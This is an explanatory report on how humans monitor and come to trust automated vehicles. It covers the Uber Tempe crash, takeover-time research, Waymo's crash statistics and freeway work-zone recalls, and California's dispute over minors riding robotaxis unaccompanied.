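The recordings of this crash show how the failure happened, and that training, a ban on phones and a camera are not always enough to keep a paid observer watching. But a single crash cannot show how often such failures happen, or that the car's reliability caused the distraction. The NTSB called the operator's long looks away a typical effect of complacency, but it based that judgement on earlier research. She had put the phone in place before the car left the garage, and people also watch phones in cars with no automation.

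The car's record would have encouraged complacency. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, the company logged 37 crashes and incidents while its cars were driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Their volunteers did several flight-simulation tasks at once while monitoring an automated system that handled another. They missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. In a related experiment by Singh and the same colleagues, also with constant reliability, even the better group missed nearly half of the failures.

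When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This qualifies the NTSB's statement that humans are very poor at monitoring automation. People can monitor it well, at least during a laboratory session in which failures keep occurring, but they do it badly when another task competes for their attention and the automation seems not to need it. In a car that drives itself without trouble for weeks, using a phone can easily become that other task.

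*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The operator's 73 laps may therefore not have protected her from complacency, and each lap without a serious failure gave her another reason not to expect one.

Making drivers watch the road does not always prevent a crash. In a Volvo experiment reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation on a test track. After half an hour, the car in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while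 looking at it.

These drivers saw the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it. Victor and colleagues concluded that engagement depends on drivers understanding that they have to act, and that looking at the road or holding the wheel does not guarantee this understanding. A garbage bag is a weak test, since a driver might reasonably decide to run over one, but the pattern fits a later analysis of the same kind of conflict. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) found that only drivers who reported high trust in the system crashed, and that requiring hands on the wheel made no difference.

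A camera might still identify some of these drivers before they crash. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and Gustavsson linked crashing to three earlier signs: looking at the road too little, responding slowly to reminders, and keeping the gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road. A monitoring system that only checked for eyes on the road would rate drivers with the third sign as attentive. An algorithm that combined the three signs was very good at distinguishing drivers who crashed from those who didn't, but it would need to perform as well with new drivers on ordinary roads before anyone relied on it.

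### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from a request or a visible hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, and the average was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People take longer when they have more time, and the longest average came from a test that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

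Drivers took an average of 2.14 seconds to respond when using driver assistance, and 2.80 seconds when using systems that let them stop watching. In experiments that compared people with and without a handheld device, holding one added an average of 1.33 seconds. Reading or watching something hands-free added only 0.29 seconds.

At motorway speed these times translate into long distances. If a car travels at speed $v$, the driver takes $t$ seconds to respond, and the car then brakes at a rate $a$, it stops after a distance of

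$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 70 miles an hour, or about 103 feet per second, the car travels about 280 feet in the 2.72 seconds before the driver does anything. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared (23 feet per second squared) takes another 230 feet, for a total of about 510. Drivers holding a device averaged 3.61 seconds across the studies, which raises the total to about 600 feet, the length of two football fields.

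The alert in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be of much use. By the same figures, an average driver would not have responded in time even if the software had given the warning a second earlier, when it recognised the emergency. According to an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss, a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over successfully. The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash.

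Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions come from these outliers, and that the 2019 meta-analysis measured how fast people took over but not how well. A newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, partly fills this gap. It found that quicker takeovers were associated with harder braking and swerving, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes, presumably because some drivers grabbed the wheel before they understood the situation. Urgency was associated with faster takeovers in the 2019 study but slower ones in the newer one, so a designer should not assume that drivers will take over faster in an urgent situation.

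A fixed warning time is therefore hard to justify. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover research, recommends predicting how long the driver will need in the current conditions and adding a buffer. This works only if the software can detect that it is about to fail. The software in Tempe did not, and a driver who gets no warning has to notice the failure before taking over.

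Some failures leave even attentive drivers almost no room to recover. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator test in which none of the 32 drivers stayed in their lane when driver assistance reached its limit in a bend. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, which tested people in a simulator by day and at night, found that they braked or steered for hazards later with assistance than when driving manually.

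Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only 5 of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car. The realism of the simulator made no significant difference to takeover times, which is mildly reassuring, but even the most realistic simulator doesn't put anyone in danger. People in an experiment also expect something to happen. Those who had been through one takeover were a second faster the next time, while someone driving their own car may go months before their first.

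Other differences could push the results either way. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* suggests that the changes it observed within ten minutes might take longer to appear in a real vehicle, where driving is more engaging. Yet trust can also build quickly on real roads. In *Do you trust me?*, people spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that an experimenter in the back seat was secretly helping to drive. Most then let the car swerve around a sudden hazard without intervening, and they may have been right, since the car was handling it. A half-hour on a test track can show that people stop expecting to act, but not how far that goes after a year of commuting. The month-long field studies suggest that it may go further.

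### When rarer failures outweigh worse watching

If people watch a reliable system less closely, improving the system might seem to make travel more dangerous. NTSB endorses the first half of this argument, writing that better automation makes an operator more likely to become complacent and miss its failures. The second half doesn't follow. The number of crashes depends on how often the system fails as well as on how often the human misses a failure:

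$$\text{crashes} = f \times m$$

Here $f$ is the number of failures per million miles that would cause a crash if nobody acted, and $m$ is the share of those failures that the driver misses. The figures below are invented to show how the two interact.

| System | Failures per million miles ($f$) | Share missed ($m$) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Improved | 10 | 20% | 2 |
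| Mature | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |

The improved system fails a tenth as often as the early one, but its drivers crash twice as often because they are 20 times as likely to miss a failure. They would have to miss no more than 10 per cent of failures to do as well as drivers of the early system. The mature system is the safest of the three, even though its drivers have stopped watching altogether. Any system that fails less than once per million miles must be safer than the early one, even if its drivers miss every failure.

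So greater reliability can lead to more crashes, but only over a certain range, and only if attention falls faster than failures do. If people driving by hand crashed 1.5 times per million miles, both the early and the mature system would be safer than ordinary driving, but the one in between would not. In later testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB linked the large majority of the 36,560 road deaths of 2018 to human error and said that automation could reduce crashes significantly. This is compatible with its findings about Tempe, because a car that prevents many ordinary mistakes can still be dangerous to test when the only safeguard is one distracted person.

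Nobody has measured where today's driver assistance falls in this table. In the Volvo experiment, 28 per cent of drivers failed to catch a single staged event. If drivers missed that share of all failures, the system would have to fail 28 times less often to break even with one whose driver missed 1 per cent. Researchers make laboratory automation fail often so that they have enough failures to count. For a system that fails once a year, they would have to follow thousands of drivers to learn how many failures people catch.

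Averages can also mislead, because failures cluster in particular situations. Uber's software could not handle a person crossing a wide road at night away from a crosswalk, however smoothly the other laps had gone. A driver who has learned from those laps that the car needs no help will be least prepared for such situations.

Designers can also affect how many failures observers miss. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people back in each car, monitored their attention in real time, left Volvo's emergency braking on and kept to 25 miles an hour. If two observers each missed 20 per cent of failures independently, only 4 per cent would escape them both. Their lapses are unlikely to be independent, though, since both have watched the same car perform well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that a faulty decision aid can sway teams as well as individuals.

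Emergency braking is the more dependable addition because it doesn't rely on a person staying alert. Uber also reported that its revised software would have identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time, but this result came from the company's own simulation of a crash whose details it already knew.

Victor and colleagues recommend that designers either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead. Shared steering is an attempt at the second approach. A driverless car takes the first, so its failure rate has to be low enough without anyone in the car watching the road.

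## Robotaxi passengers, their trust and the safety record

A robotaxi passenger doesn't have to watch the road and can't take over the driving, so the only real decision is whether to ride. People now ride far more often than they did three years ago. Their reliance has clearly grown, but ride counts don't show whether they trust the cars more or whether more trust would be justified.

### Rides, cities and surveys

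Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Weekly rides doubled about every five months up to April 2025, but the next doubling took up to 19 months. eWeek had expected a million rides a week by early 2026 if the earlier pace held.

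The number of rides also depends on how many cars Waymo has and where it is allowed to run them, so the boom and the slowdown are weak evidence about trust. In Dallas, Waymo carried nearly 150,000 people from a waiting list before it opened the service to everyone in August 2026. Many of them presumably wanted to ride before Waymo let them.

Reports differ on how many markets Waymo serves, partly because they count different things. The best recent figure for the whole network is 13 operating areas in November 2026, from WFTV (2026), relaying CNN. In July, Waymo said that anyone could download the app and ride in "over 10 cities" and that it was preparing four more, where only employees would ride at first. Its crash statistics cover only five metropolitan areas. Older totals of five or six cities were roughly right when published.

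Surveys measure trust more directly. The American motoring organisation AAA polls US drivers each year, and their trust has not risen steadily as the number of rides has grown. The share who said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle rose from 55 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2023, then fell to 66 per cent in 2024 and 61 per cent in early 2025. In the 2025 survey, 13 per cent said they would trust such a vehicle, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, and 53 per cent said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. Most respondents to a national survey have never been in a robotaxi, and some may think of a Tesla when asked about a "self-driving vehicle".

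Comparing riders with non-riders can overstate how much riding increases trust, because people who already trust robotaxis may be more likely to try one. Suppose that 300 of a city's 1,000 adults trust robotaxis and 700 do not, and that 60 per cent of the first group try one, compared with 10 per cent of the second. Of the 250 riders, 180 (72 per cent) trust the cars, compared with 120 (16 per cent) of the 750 non-riders. The gap is 56 points before any ride has changed anyone's mind. If the ride then persuades half of the 70 riders who did not trust the cars, trust among riders rises to 86 per cent. A survey would then show a gap of 70 points, of which the rides caused 14.

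These figures are invented, but the problem affects any survey that questions each person only once. Researchers could avoid it by questioning the same people before and after their first ride, or by giving free rides to people chosen by lottery. They would also have to track people who stop riding, since a survey of current customers misses anyone put off by a bad trip. Elliot Slade might be one of those people. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that, in May 2026, he and his fiancée were in a Waymo that sped through a freeway work zone with police in pursuit. He thought they were going to die. The company gave him three free rides, but he wasn't sure he would use them.

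Passengers learn little about safety even from their own rides. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers in its cities are involved in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. Someone who commutes five miles each way by robotaxi, 250 days a year, travels 2,500 miles a year and, at the human rate, would be in an injury crash about once a century on average. One would therefore expect a year without an injury crash whether the car was as safe as an average driver, five times safer or a good deal worse, and it takes a whole fleet's records to tell which is true.

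### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

The largest such comparison is Waymo's own, covering 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares the number of Waymo cars in each kind of crash, regardless of fault, with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance. The counts are derived from the reductions Waymo publishes.

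| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

The safety advantage varies with the type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the human figure, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below it.

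Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police-recorded crashes in the same areas and state estimates of how far people drove there. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives in it, because a fleet that works mostly downtown meets more hazards than one in the suburbs. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so that the human rate is comparable to that of a fleet that counts only its own cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

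Many drivers never report a minor crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report even slight contact to NHTSA. For injury crashes, the researchers correct for this by assuming that 32 per cent of them go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 per cent to a still large 74 per cent or so. The researchers make no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

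Waymo has an interest in its cars appearing safe, but it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data, most of which comes from reports it must file by law. The insurer Swiss Re also worked with Waymo on a partly independent check, comparing liability claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human-driven cars. Waymo reports that its cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. Compared with human-driven cars of recent model years, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

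The human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. It is the right comparison for judging how robotaxis affect safety on a city's roads, but a sober parent deciding whether to drive or book a ride is probably safer than the average driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. Waymo also does not fully adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

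Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so miles from earlier years may come from versions no longer in use. Waymo pools the versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and points out that studies of emergency braking do the same. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. They are right at least about scope, because the comparison leaves out freeway crashes and dangerous manoeuvres that ended without a collision.

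The serious-injury figure also rests on only three crashes. If chance alone varied the count, a fleet with a true average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 could plausibly have had three. That range implies a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent from the benchmark's 58, which is still large. The count was already three in the edition that ended in March 2026, so Waymo added none in the next 50 million miles, when the benchmark predicts about 11. Some of that difference may be due to delay, because a crash is listed as unknown until the company has the police report.

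### Why deaths take longer to compare

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough. If human drivers have $\lambda$ crashes of some kind per mile, the chance that a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would drive $N$ miles without one is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda N}$$

By the usual standard, a clean record counts as evidence that the fleet is safer once this chance falls to 5 per cent, which happens when $\lambda N$ reaches about 3. So the fleet needs to drive

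$$N \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

The benchmark for serious injuries is 0.21 per million miles, so 14 million miles without one would be enough. Deaths are much rarer. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the 36,560 road deaths of 2018 come to slightly more than one per 100 million miles. With that rate rounded to one, the fleet would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 7 per cent chance of driving 271 million miles without one.

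One fatal crash raises the requirement to about 470 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million. At its spring 2026 pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would pass 470 million in about a year. These distances are only a guide, because city streets have their own death rate and the cars and roads may change in the meantime.

Serious injuries can stand in for deaths if the same kinds of crash cause both, which is plausible when drivers speed or run red lights. But a rare but usually fatal failure would barely show up in the serious-injury count until it had happened several times.

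### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8.30 a.m., a Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary facts, which the agency may revise.

The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left at a stop sign and headed north at 17 miles an hour. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked but struck her near its front-right headlight. That side was farther from the queue, so she had already crossed most of the car's path. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A Waymo employee in Michigan called 911.

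KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to Waymo, the car slowed from 17 to under 6 miles an hour before hitting the child. Waymo also said its peer-reviewed model showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. The NTSB's preliminary facts confirm the initial speed of 17 miles an hour, but they do not give the speed at impact or compare the car with a human driver.

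If the car and the human both braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 miles an hour would take about 12 feet, and slowing from 17 to 14 would take a little over 4. To hit the girl at the same spot, the human would have to start braking about 7.5 feet later, which is 0.3 seconds at 17 miles an hour. A person could easily be that much slower than software, so Waymo's claim is believable under this assumption. To check it properly, investigators would need the moment when the girl first came into view, the reaction time Waymo assumed, and the car's braking record.

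The comparison also assumes that the human driver starts at the same speed as the Waymo. An attentive parent passing a line of cars outside a school at drop-off might already have slowed to 10 mph. Under the same assumptions, including a reaction 0.3 seconds slower than the software's, that parent would have stopped nearly 3 feet short of the girl. Slowing down in anticipation of a child would have helped more than braking sooner. But many drivers would have been going faster than 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that robotaxis keep to the limit there when many people don't, and that a faster car would have done much more harm.

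NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opens an inquiry into whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the school, the hour and the children nearby, and whether it kept to posted limits. A 15-mile-an-hour limit ended about 40 feet before the point of collision. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was therefore probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but a car pulling away gently from a stop sign could gain 2 miles an hour over that distance. The car's log should show whether it was speeding.

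The accounts differ on one detail that affects how predictable the girl's crossing was. NHTSA, writing five days after the crash, said she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, said the SUV was in a queue at a stop sign. Police said she had crossed away from a crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Children cross this way near schools often enough that a careful driver allows for it.

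### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Almost exactly a year later, California ordered Waymo's cars off the freeways for repeatedly driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's own account of the first round of incidents, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) relays the figures Waymo filed for the second.

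| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
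| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, along with Waymo's suspension of freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, which it announces the next day |

News reports give different dates for some of these events. Sataua writes that freeway rides returned gradually from late July. The company's formal filing to its regulator gives 25 June and is the better source, though many passengers may have had to wait longer. The New York Times reported the nationwide suspension on Tuesday 17 November, a day before the date Hogan gives in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The California ban took effect on the 11th, but some articles date it to the 17th, when officials spoke about it.

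On November 5, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across every lane to hold back traffic, often so crews can clear the road ahead. Even drivers who have never seen a traffic break usually realize they should stay back.

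California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering work zones, WFTV reports. The ban stays in force until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Outside California, Waymo stopped driverless freeway driving voluntarily. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 areas, and it continues to test there with specialists behind the wheel.

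A recall here means a change to software, since Waymo owns the cars. One of the November recalls covers the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on the fix when it announced the recall. The other concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. On 8 May, a Waymo stopped when an officer told it to. According to AutoSpies, passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished the update for these junctions on 6 November, two weeks before the public heard of the recall.

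In January Riggs had told KQED that the fleet learns as it grows and shouldn't make the same error twice. The June software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one, but by October cars were entering closed lanes again. The new software may still have made such entries rarer, but nobody outside the company can tell without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after.

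### A good average with a repeated failure

None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, Waymo says. They don't contradict its crash figures, which leave out freeways in any case. But a good average could hide a failure like this even if it did cause crashes. Let $p$ be the share of miles that a fleet drives in some unusual situation, $r_2$ its crash rate there and $r_1$ its rate everywhere else, both as multiples of the human rate. Its overall rate is

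$$r = (1-p)\,r_1 + p\,r_2$$

A fleet could crash 80 per cent less often than human drivers overall and still be a serious danger to anyone repairing the road. This would be true of a hypothetical fleet that crashed 0.15 times as often as people do on ordinary roads and 50 times as often in closed lanes, if it drove one mile in a thousand in closed lanes.

Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake, but one driver's error is little guide to what the next driver will do. Waymo's cars share their software, so when one makes this mistake others may repeat it, as seven did on a single day in May. The shared software makes the failure more dangerous to a road crew, which may face several cars in one shift, but also easier to correct if the fix works. Violations involving stopped school buses also continued after a Waymo software fix.

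Passengers are very unlikely to discover such a failure themselves. Waymo logged 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November and gave perhaps three million rides in that time. That is about one incident for every 260,000 rides, so someone who took ten rides a week could expect to wait 500 years to experience one. The risk per freeway ride was higher, but the published totals don't show how many rides used freeways. Nearly every passenger would have finished the ride trusting the car more, including on the kind of road where regulators were about to ban it.

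Passengers therefore have to rely largely on evidence from outside their own rides to calibrate their trust in a robotaxi. The evidence supports trusting a Waymo more than an average human driver on surface streets in the five cities, but not on a freeway at night with a lane closed. Passengers can't easily apply that distinction themselves, because they don't know where lanes are closed when they book a ride. California applied it for them by closing the freeways to Waymo and leaving the streets open.

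Reimer thinks companies could help passengers set their expectations by being more open about what their cars can't do. "You get in it, you expect it to work perfectly," he told Sataua, adding that we shouldn't. But this openness can lose companies business. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in remarks that WFTV reprinted that airport trips are a large part of the business Waymo hopes to win, and that those trips depend on freeways. A passenger can still reach San Francisco's airport by surface streets, though the trip is less pleasant.

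## Parents who send children in driverless cars

A parent who books a robotaxi for a child accepts the risk on the child's behalf and is usually somewhere else during the ride. Some parents in San Francisco and Los Angeles began sending children without an adult even though California's regulator and Waymo's terms required one in the car. Waymo now offers accounts for riders as young as 13 in eight areas outside California.

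### How an exception became routine

On a Saturday in November 2025, Laura Mancuso's 15-year-old daughter needed to get across San Francisco to a friend's house after dark. Mancuso was at an event, her husband was looking after their younger son, and driving there and back would have taken a couple of hours. They put the Waymo app on the girl's phone, connected it to her father's account and paid $39.75. Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle article, quotes Mancuso saying that her peers now find this "totally acceptable". The ride cost about $20 for each hour it saved a parent, and one such ride a week would cost about $2,000 a year.

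Other families in the article used driverless cars for more than one-off emergencies. Megan Schmidt has a 14-year-old daughter and an 11-year-old son. She said that when she is at a friend's house and the children need a lift, the parents say "get them a Waymo", and that all the children have the app. Another mother, who withheld her name in case Waymo closed her account, said her 14-year-old daughter took a robotaxi about once a week and that this was normal among the girl's friends.

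Schmidt's description sounds like habit, because the same situation produces the same response with little discussion. But a quotation can't show whether the parents still weigh up each ride. Approval from friends and the small chance of getting caught may explain just as well why the practice spread. Waymo's cabin cameras help it identify riders who break the age rule, but the company says it tries to respect customers' privacy, so it partly depends on people being honest.

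Friends' good experiences are little better evidence of safety than a passenger's own rides. A hundred families who each book one five-mile ride a week travel 26,000 miles a year together. Even if robotaxis crashed as often as human drivers do in Waymo's cities, those families would see only about one injury crash in ten years.

Knoll, writing for the New York Times, met 13-year-old Alexis Muñoz in Los Angeles as a Waymo arrived to take her home from school. Her parents have three children. Her mother, Verónica Rivera, is a psychiatric social worker who usually can't leave work until six, and her father gets home even later. The family had tried Uber and Lyft, but drivers often cancelled when they found out the passenger was a minor. They had also tried HopSkipDrive, a service for students, but they had to book it in advance, and the drivers left if a child was late.

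Most of the parents Knoll describes like driverless cars mainly because there is no driver who might be drunk, behave badly or prey on a child. Alexis said that with nobody else in the car she didn't have to worry about feeling uncomfortable. The San Francisco parents also preferred a robotaxi to a lift from a 16-year-old who had just passed the driving test. Mancuso said that if she had drunk a martini and her daughter rang from the beach at 10 p.m., she would not tell her to take the bus.

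Waymo's safety record on city streets compares well with the average driver's, and a newly licensed teenager is probably worse than average, so a child is probably safer there in a Waymo than with a teenage driver. It is much less certain that the child is safer than with a sober parent. With no driver, there is no risk that the driver will harm the child, but the child may still meet strangers at either end of the trip.

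All of this evidence is anecdotal. The interviews show that some parents regularly send their children in driverless cars, and why, but not how common this is. Reporters looked for families who use robotaxis, and parents who tried one and gave up had little reason to come forward. Knoll found that the Los Angeles families who sent children this way were mainly middle and upper class.

### How teen accounts work

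Waymo introduced teen accounts in metropolitan Phoenix in July 2025, for ages 14 to 17. It extended them to Nashville on 22 September 2026 and to Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando, San Antonio and Tampa in December, according to Infobae. By then the minimum age was 13. Uber, whose teenage passengers normally ride with human drivers, is testing rides for children from the age of ten in three American cities.

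To set up an account, a parent sends an invitation from the Waymo app to the teenager's email address. The teenager downloads the app and accepts, which links the two accounts. A parent can link up to five teenagers and gets the receipts for their rides. The teenager can bring guests aged 13 or over, up to four passengers in all, but nobody may sit in the driver's seat. Children under 13 need an adult with them, and so do teenagers who travel to a Waymo city outside the eight areas.

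In Phoenix, parents could at first follow a Waymo trip only if the teenager chose to share it. Claims Journal contrasted this with Uber, which notified parents automatically and let them check progress at any time. Infobae reports that Waymo has now announced automatic tracking, which texts parents a link to follow the car when the teenager books it. On its help page, however, Waymo still tells teenagers to press a "Share Trip" button. Automatic tracking gives a 16-year-old less privacy but lets parents see where the car is without relying on the child's cooperation.

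If something goes wrong, a support agent contacts the teenager and stays in touch until the problem is solved. The agent can bring the parent into a three-way call or send another Waymo to finish the trip. In Phoenix, Waymo said it had given these agents special training.

In January 2026 a Waymo spokesperson said that hundreds of Phoenix families used teen accounts each week. That is few compared with the hundreds of thousands of rides Waymo was giving, and too few for separate crash statistics on teenagers. Parents in the newer areas have another reason for caution. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers five metropolitan areas, and Phoenix is the only one of the eight areas with teen accounts that it includes. FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* notes that Waymo had taken its cars off the freeways the month before, so the teenagers will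 at least be on city streets.

### California's rule on unaccompanied minors

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission sets the terms for carrying paying passengers in them. The commission's rule on children dates from a 2020 decision. Claycord's *Complaint Alleges Waymo Illegally Transporting Unaccompanied Minors In California* (2026) quotes the rule as "No one under 18 may travel unaccompanied", no matter who chartered the vehicle. The commission refused Waymo's request to change this rule.

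In March 2026, branches of the Service Employees International Union, whose members include Uber and Lyft drivers, filed a complaint asking the California Public Utilities Commission to fine Waymo and suspend its permit. According to the commission's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), Waymo admitted that people had used its service to transport unaccompanied minors but denied that this broke the law. It pointed to the numbered order in the 2020 decision, which requires carriers to make sure that only adults can charter the service. Waymo interprets this to mean that a minor may ride alone in a car that a parent has hired but may not hire one.

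That reading is hard to reconcile with the sentence Claycord quotes, which applies regardless of who did the hiring. In a draft order from August 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission also called the practice "explicitly disallowed" by its regulations. Waymo seemed to accept this in a January 2026 filing, a few months before the dispute, when it asked the commission to lift "the prohibition on the transportation of unaccompanied minors" (Waymo, 2026). The wording of a request doesn't settle what the law means, but it weakens the later argument that no such prohibition existed.

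Waymo also accused the union of having unclean hands, because ride-hail drivers had broken the commission's rules on carrying unaccompanied minors. This may matter to the legal case, but it doesn't affect whether a 14-year-old is safe alone in a Waymo.

The commission is considering that second question in a separate proceeding, which will set rules for the whole industry. Waymo argued there that the risks are broadly the same as in ride-hail cars and on public transport, which minors can already use. It proposed to carry 14- to 17-year-olds with their parents' permission and to adopt the safeguards that apply to minors in ride-hail cars, except those about drivers. San Francisco's County Transportation Authority asked the commission to keep the ban because the industry was still in a "nascent state". Hector Castellanos, an Uber and Lyft driver, said in the union's press release that if something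 went wrong, nobody would be there to protect or comfort a child.

Castellanos has a commercial interest in the outcome, but he identifies the central disagreement. He sees the driver as someone who could help the child, while many parents see a stranger who could do harm. The ride-hail rules reflect both views, requiring background checks on drivers as well as driver training, safe pick-up and drop-off procedures, and live tracking for parents. A driverless car has no driver to check, but somebody still has to do what the driver was trained to do. The commission therefore asked whether companies should have support staff dedicated to minors and run background checks on employees who deal with them.

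Waymo's comparison with public transport also omits that a child who feels ill on a bus can speak to the driver or another passenger. But those passengers include strangers whom a parent may fear, so it isn't obvious whether a child is safer on a bus or in a driverless car. The dangers differ, and the same rule may not suit both.

In a filing, Waymo said each company should set its own minimum age. It also opposed a standard for how quickly support staff must answer passengers and a requirement to report response times. It argued that these times may change as fleets grow, and that there was no sign of unreasonable waits in general. That argument is weak where children ride alone, because the support agent is the nearest thing to an adult in the car, and parents can't judge how far to rely on one without knowing how long a child might wait. Within a year of the filing, Waymo lowered its own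 minimum age from 14 to 13.

The ban was still in place in the latest decisions. On 14 August 2026, California Public Utilities Commission staff approved an expansion of Waymo's service in which account holders must still be at least 18 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Before approving it, staff asked Waymo how it kept unaccompanied minors out of its cars. Waymo described age checks when people open accounts, detection and intervention inside the car, and penalties for breaking its terms. Staff accepted this as responsive to their question, which does not mean they found that the measures work.

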